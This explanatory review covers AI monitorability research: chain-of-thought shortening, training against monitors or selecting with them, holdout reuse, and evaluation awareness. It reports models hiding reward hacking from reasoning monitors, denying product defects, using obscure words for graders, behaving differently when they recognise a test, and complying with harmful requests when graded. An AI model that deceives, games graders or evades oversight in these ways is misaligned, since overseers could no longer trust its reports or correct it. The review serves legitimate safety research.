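When the addition was information about the user's own views, no model with shortened reasoning scored more than 0.08 below its original on detection, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Some models lost more on medical questions with an added sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong diagnosis. Most models still lost 0.1 or less on these questions, but with the smallest length target all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

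The size of the loss depended much more on how far training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model than on the reasoning's final length. Olmo3-7B with the smallest target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B under the hard limit, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A developer therefore can't protect monitoring just by setting the same minimum number of tokens for every model.

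The heavily shortened models failed in different ways. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the added sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. For Qwen3-4B, the share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned the sentence only as support for a medical argument rose from 11% to 37%. Searching the reasoning for a mention of the sentence would find the second kind of failure but would not show that the sentence had decided the answer.

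Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether reading a model's reasoning on one question helped other models predict its answer to a similar one. They measured the gain in prediction accuracy as a fraction of the largest possible gain. This fraction fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models with shortened reasoning had become less consistent.

One case involved predicting diabetes from patient records. When asked the same question repeatedly, the original Olmo3-7B gave its most common answer 99.4% of the time, and a shortened version did so 83.5% of the time. The predictive value of its reasoning fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Even a complete explanation does not let an observer predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. The model's behaviour had got worse in this case, and a developer would not fix that by asking for fuller explanations.

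GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning became about 70% shorter. At similar levels of shortening, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that monitors could still detect users' views but were worse at detecting medical suggestions. Moderate shortening seems mostly safe for this kind of monitoring, while the effect of heavy shortening depends on what the monitor has to detect. Neither study tested long tasks in which a model uses tools, so these conclusions may not extend to them.

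### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tried to restore what training had removed, without using a monitor's judgement as the reward. It adapted an objective from Anwar and colleagues that rewards reasoning for making the output predictable. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for a pair is

(1/output length) × [log p(output given its own reasoning) − log(average p(output given each sampled piece of reasoning))]

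where p is the model's own probability of producing the output. Suppose the model has written four pieces of reasoning. A particular program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three, for an average of 0.3. Before the adjustment for length, the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the program were equally likely after all four, its own reasoning would give no special information about it and the reward would be 0.

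The average of this quantity over many pairs estimates the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output when the prompt is already known. Nobody has to label misconduct or decide in advance what to look for.

Anwar and colleagues prove that reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor more accurate only if the reasoning adds information that the prompt doesn't provide. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y the property the monitor looks for, such as whether a program is a hack. A monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning can be more accurate than an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)), where I is mutual information measured with natural logarithms. If the reasoning adds 0.02 units of information about hacking to what the prompt provides, the gain can't exceed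 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

But raising mutual information with the output is not sufficient, because that information has two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part concerns the property of interest, and the second concerns everything else about the output. For example, reasoning that reveals which sorting method a program will use makes the program more predictable, but it may not help a monitor tell whether the program hard-codes its answers. Training raises the total but does not determine which part grows.

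The later paper adds two features. It focuses training on the least informative reasoning, because a high average could hide a few opaque cases. It also penalises changes in the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving familiar words new private meanings. As described earlier, the number of solved problems collapsed without this statistical constraint.

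#### Recovery after shortening

Applying the objective to the shortened GPT-OSS-120B raised its GPQA-Diamond score from 3.480 to 3.657, recovering 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME. A separate comparison in the paper gives GPQA-Diamond scores about 0.19 lower for the same settings, so scores from different comparisons are not directly comparable.

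The recovered model also wrote more, with a median of 384 tokens instead of 261, so less shortening might have worked as well. In the paper's measurements, the model used 367 tokens after 100 steps of shortening and scored 3.617, nearly as high as the recovered model. On AIME, the model at 100 steps scored higher than the recovered model (3.734 compared with 3.685) and used fewer tokens (1,583 compared with 1,637). The objective seems to add little for a developer who can still choose how far to shorten, but it is more useful when the shortening has already happened.

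#### Recovery after training against a monitor

The results are stronger in a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers started from a model that had been rewarded for passing visible tests and receiving low suspicion scores. They then trained it with the new objective and compared performance on 192 held-out programming problems, with four attempts at each.

| | Starting model | New objective, with constraint | New objective, without constraint |
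|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that were hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Problems truly solved | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Hacks the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other programs the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

With the constraint, *recall* (the true positive rate) rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with only 3.9% false positives. Recall was higher without the constraint, but the monitor also produced far more false positives. Under the bell-curve assumption, these rates give a d' of about 1.4 with the constraint, 0.95 without it, and roughly zero for the starting model. The constrained models were therefore easier to monitor despite their lower recall.

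Most of the drop in undetected hacks came from the model hacking less, and a smaller part came from better detection. The starting model produced 663 hacks in 768 attempts, and the monitor missed 654 of them. The five models trained with the constraint averaged about 205 hacks each, of which the monitor missed about 131. With the same recall as on the starting model, the monitor would have missed about 202 of these.

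The researchers traced the change in behaviour by swapping reasoning between models. The starting model solved 12.0% of problems when it continued from its own reasoning and 47.6% when it continued from reasoning written by the newly trained models, which solved 48.2% themselves. The starting model could already turn honest reasoning into working code, and the new training made it produce such reasoning more often.

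Better recall could also mean that only the obvious hacks remained. A second experiment partly tests this, using a model trained to deny known product defects to customers. Recall on false denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%, while false denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases. In the scenarios where the model gave false denials both before and after, recall rose by almost the same amount, from 38.6% to 92.6%, so the loss of difficult scenarios can't explain the improvement in this experiment.

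#### Effects on other monitors

The training objective uses no monitor, so every monitor is held out. In a further test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on prompts from three safety benchmarks. Two language-model monitors and a probe then predicted from part of the model's reasoning whether its response would be unsafe. All three improved on every benchmark. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses) rose from 60.5% to 70.2% for one monitor, from 63.8% to 74.6% for the other, and from 71.4% to 80.2% for the probe.

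The reverse happened in Aether's boastful run, where one training signal damaged several channels at once. A plausible reason is that a penalty on suspicion rewards any text that lowers one monitor's score, while this objective rewards text that contains information about the output, which many monitors can use.

Testing with other monitors matters more when the training signal comes from a monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses one model to judge reasoning during reinforcement learning and three others to measure monitorability before and after. However, the training judge and one of the three evaluators are both Qwen models, so they may share errors.

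The mutual-information reward is itself a proxy that a model can overoptimise. For example, repeating the answer in the reasoning may make the output more predictable without explaining how the model reached it. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-OSS-120B during training that the evaluator rewarded reasoning from which the answer could be predicted. The share of responses whose reasoning contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The estimated mutual information rose by 26%, while the coverage rating fell from 3.81 to 3.52.

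A judge labelled only about 1% of the responses as deliberate attempts to exploit the reward, and Anwar and colleagues concluded that current models do not seem to game it. The jump in copied answers is a reason to treat that conclusion with more caution. Accuracy on the questions also differed between the two conditions, so copying may not explain the whole rise in mutual information. But the mutual information estimate rose while an independent rating of the reasoning fell, which is the usual sign that a proxy has been optimized too hard.

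## Using a test to choose a model or to train it

A developer can use a monitor without training against it, by running it on finished models and discarding the ones it flags. The results can be very different from those of training against the monitor, even though this may look like a milder form of the same pressure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post that collects arguments on both sides, summarises an example from Matt MacDermott (2025) that shows why.

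Suppose a developer has a long list of training recipes, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended and isn't hiding other aims. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because a small change to the parameters of any failing model would make it pass without changing its aims. For 100 recipes, the numbers work out as follows:

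| | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Models that pass untouched | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Models that pass after the developer trains every failure until it passes | 10 | 90 | 10% |

If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another training recipe, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18 in 100 models pass, this takes about 5.6 recipes on average (1/0.18). Training the failed models to pass takes less work, but every model then passes, so the test can no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones.

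The 50% follows from the numbers given, but the 10% in the last row also depends on how training works. MacDermott thinks training would probably teach misaligned models to pass the test without changing their aims, since that is easier, though he grants that this isn't strictly a mathematical result. Training would match selection only if it gave the right aims to 40 of the 81 misaligned models that failed the test.

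Selecting models with a poor test helps little. In MacDermott's weaker case, only 1% of recipes work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Passing improves the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or only about a 2% chance. Adding tests helps if their mistakes are unrelated. In the main example, 8.1 of the 9 remaining aligned models and 0.9 of the 9 misaligned ones would pass a second test of the same quality, raising the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%. If the same misaligned models pass both tests, the second adds almost nothing.

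### Each retry must be a fresh draw

The 50% figure assumes that each new model has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. Recipes from one company may instead succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt then still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but each earlier failure lowers that chance, to 10% after one and about 1% after two. A developer who keeps training models until one passes ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time, no more often than without the test.

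Restarting training from a saved point can also fail to produce an independent attempt. If a model acquired its bad aims in the first half of training, repeating the second half won't give it a new chance of alignment. A comment on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* says that restarting works as a pure filter only as long as the attempts are independent.

Small repairs are a more common problem. A full training run is expensive, so a developer whose model fails may adjust the data, train a little longer and test again. Suppose such repairs get 10% of the failing models past the test without changing their aims. The passing models now include 9.1 aligned and 17.1 misaligned ones, so the chance that a passing model is aligned drops from 50% to 35%. If repairs get half of the failing models past the test, the chance drops to 16%. The procedure is then closer to training on the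 test than to selecting with it, even if the developer never used the test score to calculate a parameter update.

Critics raised this objection to the alignment assessment that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had tested successive snapshots of the model and used the results to guide further training. If a developer keeps training until a snapshot passes, that snapshot may be aligned, but it may also be deceiving the testers or have learned to behave well only in the tested situations. An outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had advised against deploying an early snapshot but did not test the released model.

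Anthropic staff replied that they had mostly searched for new inputs that would make the model misbehave, which is harder to tune to than a fixed set of questions. They had also chosen not to train the model on examples resembling their blackmail test, because they considered that too narrow a fix. But they had not kept any test aside until the end, and they agreed that repeated training against their best search methods would eventually cause the same problem. The critics wanted some tests run only on the final version. Such a test stops being held out once a model fails it, because the developer will then probably use the result to decide what to fix.

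### How repeated testing wears out a test set

Reusing a test also causes a statistical problem that has nothing to do with deception. A test set is a sample of questions, so a model's score on it differs by chance from its score on all questions of that kind. If a developer chooses k models in advance and tests them on n questions, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

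When 100 models are tested on 10,000 questions, all the scores are within 2.0 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence. With 10,000 models, the margin grows only to 2.5 points.

This guarantee fails once earlier scores influence later models. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that when a team changes its model after seeing a score, the model comes to depend on those particular test questions. Statisticians call this *adaptive* use of the data. The score may then keep rising while real performance stays the same.

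*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how quickly this can happen with an attack on a leaderboard of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits k sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of questions. With 4,000 questions and 400 submissions, a rough calculation gives an apparent accuracy of 57%, although the attacker would score 50% on new questions.

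Developers can do something similar without intending an attack if they try many prompts or data mixtures and combine those that raised the score, because this also adds up lucky results. According to *The Generic Holdout*, a test set of n examples can support a number of questions exponential in n if the analyst fixes them in advance, but only a number proportional to n if each question may depend on earlier answers.

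### Holdout sets that reveal less

One remedy is to tell the developer less about each result. The reusable holdout of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, places an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout data. The analyst can examine the training data freely. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout does the following:

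1. It calculates the result on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 with some random noise added, it returns the training result.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a model scores 84.0% on the training data and 83.5% on the holdout data, the analyst sees 84.0% and learns only that the two scores are close. If the holdout score is 79%, the analyst sees 79% with some noise added and uses up part of the budget. The noise limits how much any single holdout example can influence the answers, a property known as *differential privacy*. The number of queries can be exponential in n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than n².

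The guarantee requires a lot of data. The formula in the proof gives a holdout set of about 17 million examples for 1,000 queries, a budget of 10 and a 95% chance that the answers are within 10 percentage points of the truth. Smaller sets may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder does better because it tracks only the best result so far instead of estimating the quality of every model. Its operator chooses a margin η, and the Ladder calculates each new model's error rate on the holdout set. If this rate is lower than the last reported rate by more than η, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the last reported rate. For example, with a margin of 1 point and a last reported rate of 20%, a model with an error rate of 19.4% leaves the reported rate at 20%, while a model with an error rate of 18.7% changes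 it to 19%.

Each new report has to beat the last by the margin, so the reported rate can change only about 1/η times. The reports therefore contain little information about the holdout set, however many models the developer submits. After k submissions, the chance that the reported rate differs from the true error of the best model by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4k/η) + 1)

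With a suitable margin, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √((log k)/n).

The Ladder's guarantee also needs more data than most safety tests contain. By this formula, keeping the error within 10 points after 1,000 submissions, with 95% confidence, takes more than 40,000 examples. The method did much better than its guarantee in a simulated attack with 4,000 labels, where its score stayed within the range expected by chance while an ordinary leaderboard's score was strongly inflated. The simulation used a version that sets its own margin by checking whether each improvement is large compared with the variation between examples, which Blum and Hardt describe as a mainly heuristic check.

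Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest. The Ladder's rankings were very close to the originals, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the method does little harm but not that it reduces overfitting. They suggest that reuse often does little damage, as in the Kaggle competitions described earlier, because analysts who only check whether a new model clearly beats their best one are already following the Ladder's rule.

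Opening several accounts weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams inside a company would have a similar effect if they tested on the same holdout set and shared what they learned.

These methods keep a score accurate only for the kind of question in the test set. If a monitor never detects a certain type of misconduct, a model that has learned it will pass on fresh examples too, and the Ladder will correctly report an excellent score. The methods also assume that the developer sees only the reported number, but an engineer who reads the failed transcripts learns far more.

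### The dispute over training against monitors

Some researchers want developers to keep monitors out of training altogether, while others think that would give up a useful way to correct models.

Developers already train models with human and AI judges of good behaviour, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that the results have been fairly good, despite problems such as reward hacking and models overselling unfinished work. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, argues that all such training optimises a proxy. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training with a judge of behaviour but forbid training with a probe, and thinks experiments should settle the question. Probes might also help detect what behaviour doesn't reveal, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew it was being watched.

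Leaving a known fault in place also has a downside. One commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* discusses faults that are frequent but individually minor, such as deliberately doing poor work. The commenter argues that researchers gain little from seeing the same failures again and could rely on the model more if those failures were removed.

The opposing argument is that training against a test or monitor makes it unreliable as a measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on its reasoning or on the tools used to read it. John Wentworth also objects to training on output, because penalising visible faults also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Another commenter on the scheming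 post adds that companies have an incentive to claim that the training worked, and that the claim is harder to disprove once they have trained away the most obvious evidence against it.

The opponents' best-known evidence is an OpenAI experiment in which penalising signs of reward hacking in a model's reasoning hid the hacking without stopping it. Josh Levy objected that the monitor checked the model's reasoning but not its actions, so hiding the intention was the easiest way to score well. A monitor that also checked the code might have made honest work easier than concealment. This objection limits what the experiment shows about monitors in general, but it doesn't weaken the case against penalising reasoning alone.

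Supporters of training against monitors don't defend it in every form. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* and the work it reviews suggest several conditions:

- *The detector should be accurate.* In experiments by the research organisation FAR.AI, models trained with reinforcement learning against a lie detector that caught less than about 70% of lies went on to lie more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time.
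- *A probe should stay fixed during training.* Nanda expects that developers could probably train a new probe afterwards. If they keep retraining the probe as the model changes, the model may stop representing the concept in any way that a probe can read.
- *The response should address the cause.* Developers can repair the task that allowed cheating, discard the affected examples or teach a general principle. A simple penalty is more likely to teach concealment.

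Opponents want developers to hold out at least one detector, training against neither it nor anything similar. The researcher Bronson Schoen calls this the central requirement. He also objects that companies tend to assume a technique is safe until somebody proves that it causes concealment, when they should have to show first that it doesn't. The post also favours held-out detectors, but suggests that training against every detector might be acceptable if they are diverse enough. Schoen's position seems stronger, because without a held-out detector nobody could tell whether the detectors had been diverse enough.

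### A proposed rule

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* turns the dispute into a calculation. A *scheming* model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Training might produce an aligned model, a weak schemer that the monitor can catch, or a strong schemer that it can't, with probabilities A, W and S.

In the post's example, the monitor catches scheming in about 60% of the saved versions, so W = 0.6. If S is 0.1, then A is 0.3. If training removes the weak schemers and leaves the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers unchanged, the chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%, but the chance of a strong schemer also rises, from 10% to 25%.

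Let R be the factor by which training changes the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. Afterwards, the ratio is R × A/S, so the chance of a strong schemer is S/(S + R × A). This is no higher than S when S + R × A is at least 1. Since A + W + S = 1, the condition is

R ≥ 1 + W/A

In the example, R must be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. In MacDermott's example, training changes the ratio of aligned to undetected misaligned models from 10:9 to 10:90, so R is only 0.1.

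The rule implies that a developer should be more cautious about training when the monitor flags more of the saved versions. More flagged examples mean more weak schemers for training to turn into strong ones, even though they might seem to make the training more effective. According to the post, many examples from a single version may be less worrying than examples spread across many versions.

The condition treats weak schemers as harmless because the monitor can catch them, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a weak schemer does a quarter as much harm as a strong one, perhaps because the monitor sometimes catches it too late. The expected harm before training is then 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.25, in units of one strong schemer's harm. Training with R = 1 leaves a 25% chance of a strong schemer, so the expected harm is the same, and any R above 1 makes training worthwhile.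 The post includes a version of this exception, saying that even weak schemers may be too dangerous to keep if people are about to hand important decisions over to the model.

Nobody yet knows how to measure R reliably. The post suggests training against some monitors and checking the result with others that make unrelated errors, but a commenter doubts that enough such monitors exist. Aether's finding that training against a probe can damage language-model monitors supports that doubt. The post's author accepts that the rule replaces one rough judgement (whether to train) with another (how well the training will generalise). Developers can base the second judgement on evidence when hidden tests can verify the fault, as with some coding faults. But a developer with only one good monitor for scheming has no independent way to check whether training against it worked, which is a strong reason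 to keep that monitor out of training.

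## Training on test-like scenes and models that recognise tests

A safety test can become uninformative even if the developer never trains on it, because the training data may contain similar scenes. Many safety tests are *honeypots*, staged situations that give a model a chance to commit serious misconduct and suggest that it could get away with it. A developer who wants a model to resist such opportunities may write similar scenes, reward good behaviour in them, and then use honeypots to measure progress.

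Suppose in every training scene an agent at a fictional company finds a colleague's password in a suspiciously convenient email. The agent earns a high reward for leaving the password alone and a low one for using it. The model can earn the full reward by learning not to use other people's passwords, or by learning to leave passwords alone when the company is fictional and the email is convenient. Both work because the data contains no other cases. Training strengthens whatever features of the text predict the rewarded action, and in these scenes the signs of staging predict it as well as the password does.

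Other training may then make the model behave differently in staged scenes and ordinary tasks. If ordinary coding tasks reward finishing the job by any available means, the model gets the most reward by using passwords in those tasks and leaving them alone in staged scenes, so its good behaviour comes to depend on signs of a test.

Models can detect signs that they are being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. The models cited clues such as formatting and synthetic web pages. They could often tell what a test was for, but all of them overestimated how often they were in one. Newer models appear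 to be better at recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

A little arithmetic shows how recognition distorts a score. Let a be the share of test cases that the model takes for a test, and b the share of real cases that it takes for one. If it behaves well in a proportion G of the cases it takes for tests and a proportion H of the others, then

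test score = aG + (1 − a)H

rate in real use = bG + (1 − b)H

and the test score exceeds the rate in real use by (a − b)(G − H). In this invented example, a is 80% and b is 10%:

| | Good behaviour in cases taken for tests | Good behaviour in other cases | Test score | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| After training, general improvement | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
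| After training, behaviour depends on recognition | 98% | 72% | 93% | 75% |

The test gives 93% whether the model has improved in general or mostly in scenes that look like tests.

### Evidence that would separate the two

Observing the model in real use would distinguish the last two rows of the table, but serious misconduct is rare and a developer would rather find it before release. Another method is to suppress the model's recognition of tests. Researchers record the model's activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that don't, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction representing "this is a test". They then push the activations away from that direction while the model takes the test, which is called *steering*. If steering cut recognition in the example from 80% to 10%, the generally improved model would still score 93%, while the other model's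 score would drop to 75%.

Counting how often a model writes "this looks like a test" isn't enough to show whether recognising tests changes its behaviour. A model may write this and behave as it would have anyway, or it may recognise the test without writing so.

A developer would also need a control to find out whether the test-like scenes are responsible. They could train one copy of a model on honeypot scenes and another on the same number of ethical decisions in ordinary settings. If steering made only the first copy behave worse, the honeypot scenes would be the likely cause.

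### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

No developer has published that experiment, but comparing two of Anthropic's models is a rough substitute. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the newer model. According to the quoted passages, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots, including some like its own agentic misalignment tests. It dropped these prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 and trained that model on chats in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution. Anthropic also said it had removed parts of its training that accidentally encouraged reasoning about tests.

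Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test roughly as often as Sonnet 4.5, though less often than the smaller Haiku 4.5. If the honeypot prompts had been the main reason that models do this, Opus 4.5's rate should have been much lower.

This result counts against the honeypot prompts as the main cause, but they may still have contributed. Opus 4.5 is a larger and more capable model, and might have recognised tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 if both had received the same training. Anthropic also suspected that the replacement training contributed to test recognition, because it encouraged Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind a user's prompt. Removing one cause while adding another could leave the rate unchanged. It is also unclear from the forum post whether Anthropic removed anything besides the honeypot prompts.

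Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about equally often, but steering affected them differently. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of being in a test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often. The same intervention made Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but had little effect on its misbehaviour. Only Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, then, seemed to depend on recognising tests. This is what one would expect if honeypot training mainly changes what a model does after it recognises a test. The post offers a similar guess, that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to do the right thing.

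Comparing two models that differ in many ways can't confirm this. Steering may also have worked less well on Opus 4.5. Anthropic steered only at the middle layer of the network and did not eliminate every mention of tests, and the post's author wanted it to steer at several layers until none remained. A commenter replied that even this might not be enough, since steering could make the model less likely to mention the test without making it less aware of it. Anthropic had tried to account for tests the model recognised without saying so by also steering on tests in which it never mentioned being tested. Anthropic also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and in obvious tests the imagined user sometimes said "this is a test".

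Anthropic says in the Opus 4.5 system card that it did not train on the model's chain of thought. This makes it less likely that the model's rate of mentioning tests is low because it learned not to mention them.

### Reasoning about graders without safety tests in training

Stronger evidence that honeypot training isn't necessary comes from OpenAI's o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied saved versions of the model from a stretch of capabilities-only reinforcement learning before any safety training. During that stretch, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

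Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) prefer a broader concept, *metagaming*, a term borrowed from tabletop games. A model is metagaming when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. For example, a model that reasons about whether hidden tests will catch its shortcut is metagaming, even if it takes no position on whether it is being trained, tested or used. Metagaming rose on both capability and alignment tests.

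Their explanation is that every task in this kind of training has a grader, and a model that works out what the grader checks tends to score higher. The habit of thinking about the grader then appears in safety tests that the training never targeted. This spillover from capability training can change what a safety score means even if the model misbehaves just as often. In one task, the model fills in a survey about the powers it would like and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. During training it reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start.

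In a task about falsifying a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model wrote more about everything.

Another of their comparisons suggests that the model reasons about tests when doing so could affect its choice. In one version of a question-answering task, the instructions say that the model is being tested and that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. In the control version, a score below the threshold blocks deployment, so the model has no reason to underperform on purpose. The instructions mentioned the test in both versions, but signs of test awareness increased during training only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform.

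The o3 results show that capability training alone can produce this reasoning. They don't show whether honeypot scenes also have an effect, because the stretch of training studied contained none. They also leave open how the reasoning affects behaviour. Schoen and colleagues had earlier found that the finished o3's remarks about tests influenced how often it misbehaved, but in many of the tasks here the model kept misbehaving at a high or rising rate while metagaming often.

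#### After safety training

OpenAI's later training did not reliably remove metagaming. On an impossible coding task, the share of samples with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of capability training and the released model. On the question-answering task, that share rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

In the log task, metagaming dropped from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned to stop writing about the grader. The earlier findings on training against monitors make the second a serious possibility.

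Even when a model writes about oversight, a reader may miss it. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading it, and researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review. Counts of voiced awareness are therefore probably too low. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

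### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

A model that reasons about its grader isn't necessarily trying to please it, and a model can try to please its grader without writing anything down. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a method for measuring whether a model tries to please its grader, using only the model's choices. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes the method while attempting to replicate it. The researchers take saved versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and fine-tune copies of each on invented documents about what the grader likes and what some other authority likes, such as users or the law. They then track whose preferences the copies follow.

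The copies receive opposite beliefs, so subtracting one copy's rate of cautious advice from the other's cancels out any effect that both sets of documents share, such as making the model more cautious in general. For example, one copy might read that the grader prefers cautious advice and another that it prefers bold advice. If the first gives cautious advice in 60% of cases and the second in 50%, the belief about the grader has shifted their choices by 10 points. If the gap grows to 40 points in copies made from a later version (75% and 35%), while the effect of beliefs about users hasn't changed, then training has made the model more responsive to its grader in particular.

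In ordinary safety tests, a model optimising for a high score and a model with good values may choose the same action. This approach separates them by changing which action scores highly. But it relies on the documents being equally convincing at every stage. If later versions of the model absorb new facts more readily, beliefs about the grader will have more effect for that reason, which is why the comparison with beliefs about users or the law matters.

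vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This replication, which vigji carried out during a training course, is a reason not to assume that all such training produces models that seek reward. It says less about models that have had much more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3.

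Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more dramatic case, an August 2026 Anthropic experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. It refused harmful requests that had nothing to do with grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, as reliably as the normal model did. But it complied with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

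Here the model behaved well only when requests did not look like tests. An evaluator using ordinary-looking requests would have found nothing wrong, while one using visibly graded tasks would have concluded that the model was dangerous everywhere. In the formula above, G is smaller than H, so recognising the test makes the model's score too low instead of too high.

### Six models that did worse in the test

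Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models at OpenAI behaved worse when they knew they were in a test. Researchers have usually worried about the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen compared agents' success in a safety test with their success in comparable situations from real use. In both, agents on long tasks ran into a warning, restriction or other obstacle and had to decide what to do about it.

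According to figures reported by the news site Infobae, all six models did worse in a test of whether agents respect warnings than in real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

Hsu and Arnesen favour the explanation that models guess what a test is for, and sometimes guess wrong. Among attempts that correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, 61.3% succeeded, compared with 46.1% of all attempts. Only 22.8% succeeded among those that assumed the test was about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The mistake is understandable, because a warning in a file is also text that tells the agent what to do. An agent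 that believes an attacker planted the warning will think that ignoring it is the safe choice, and will therefore fail the test.

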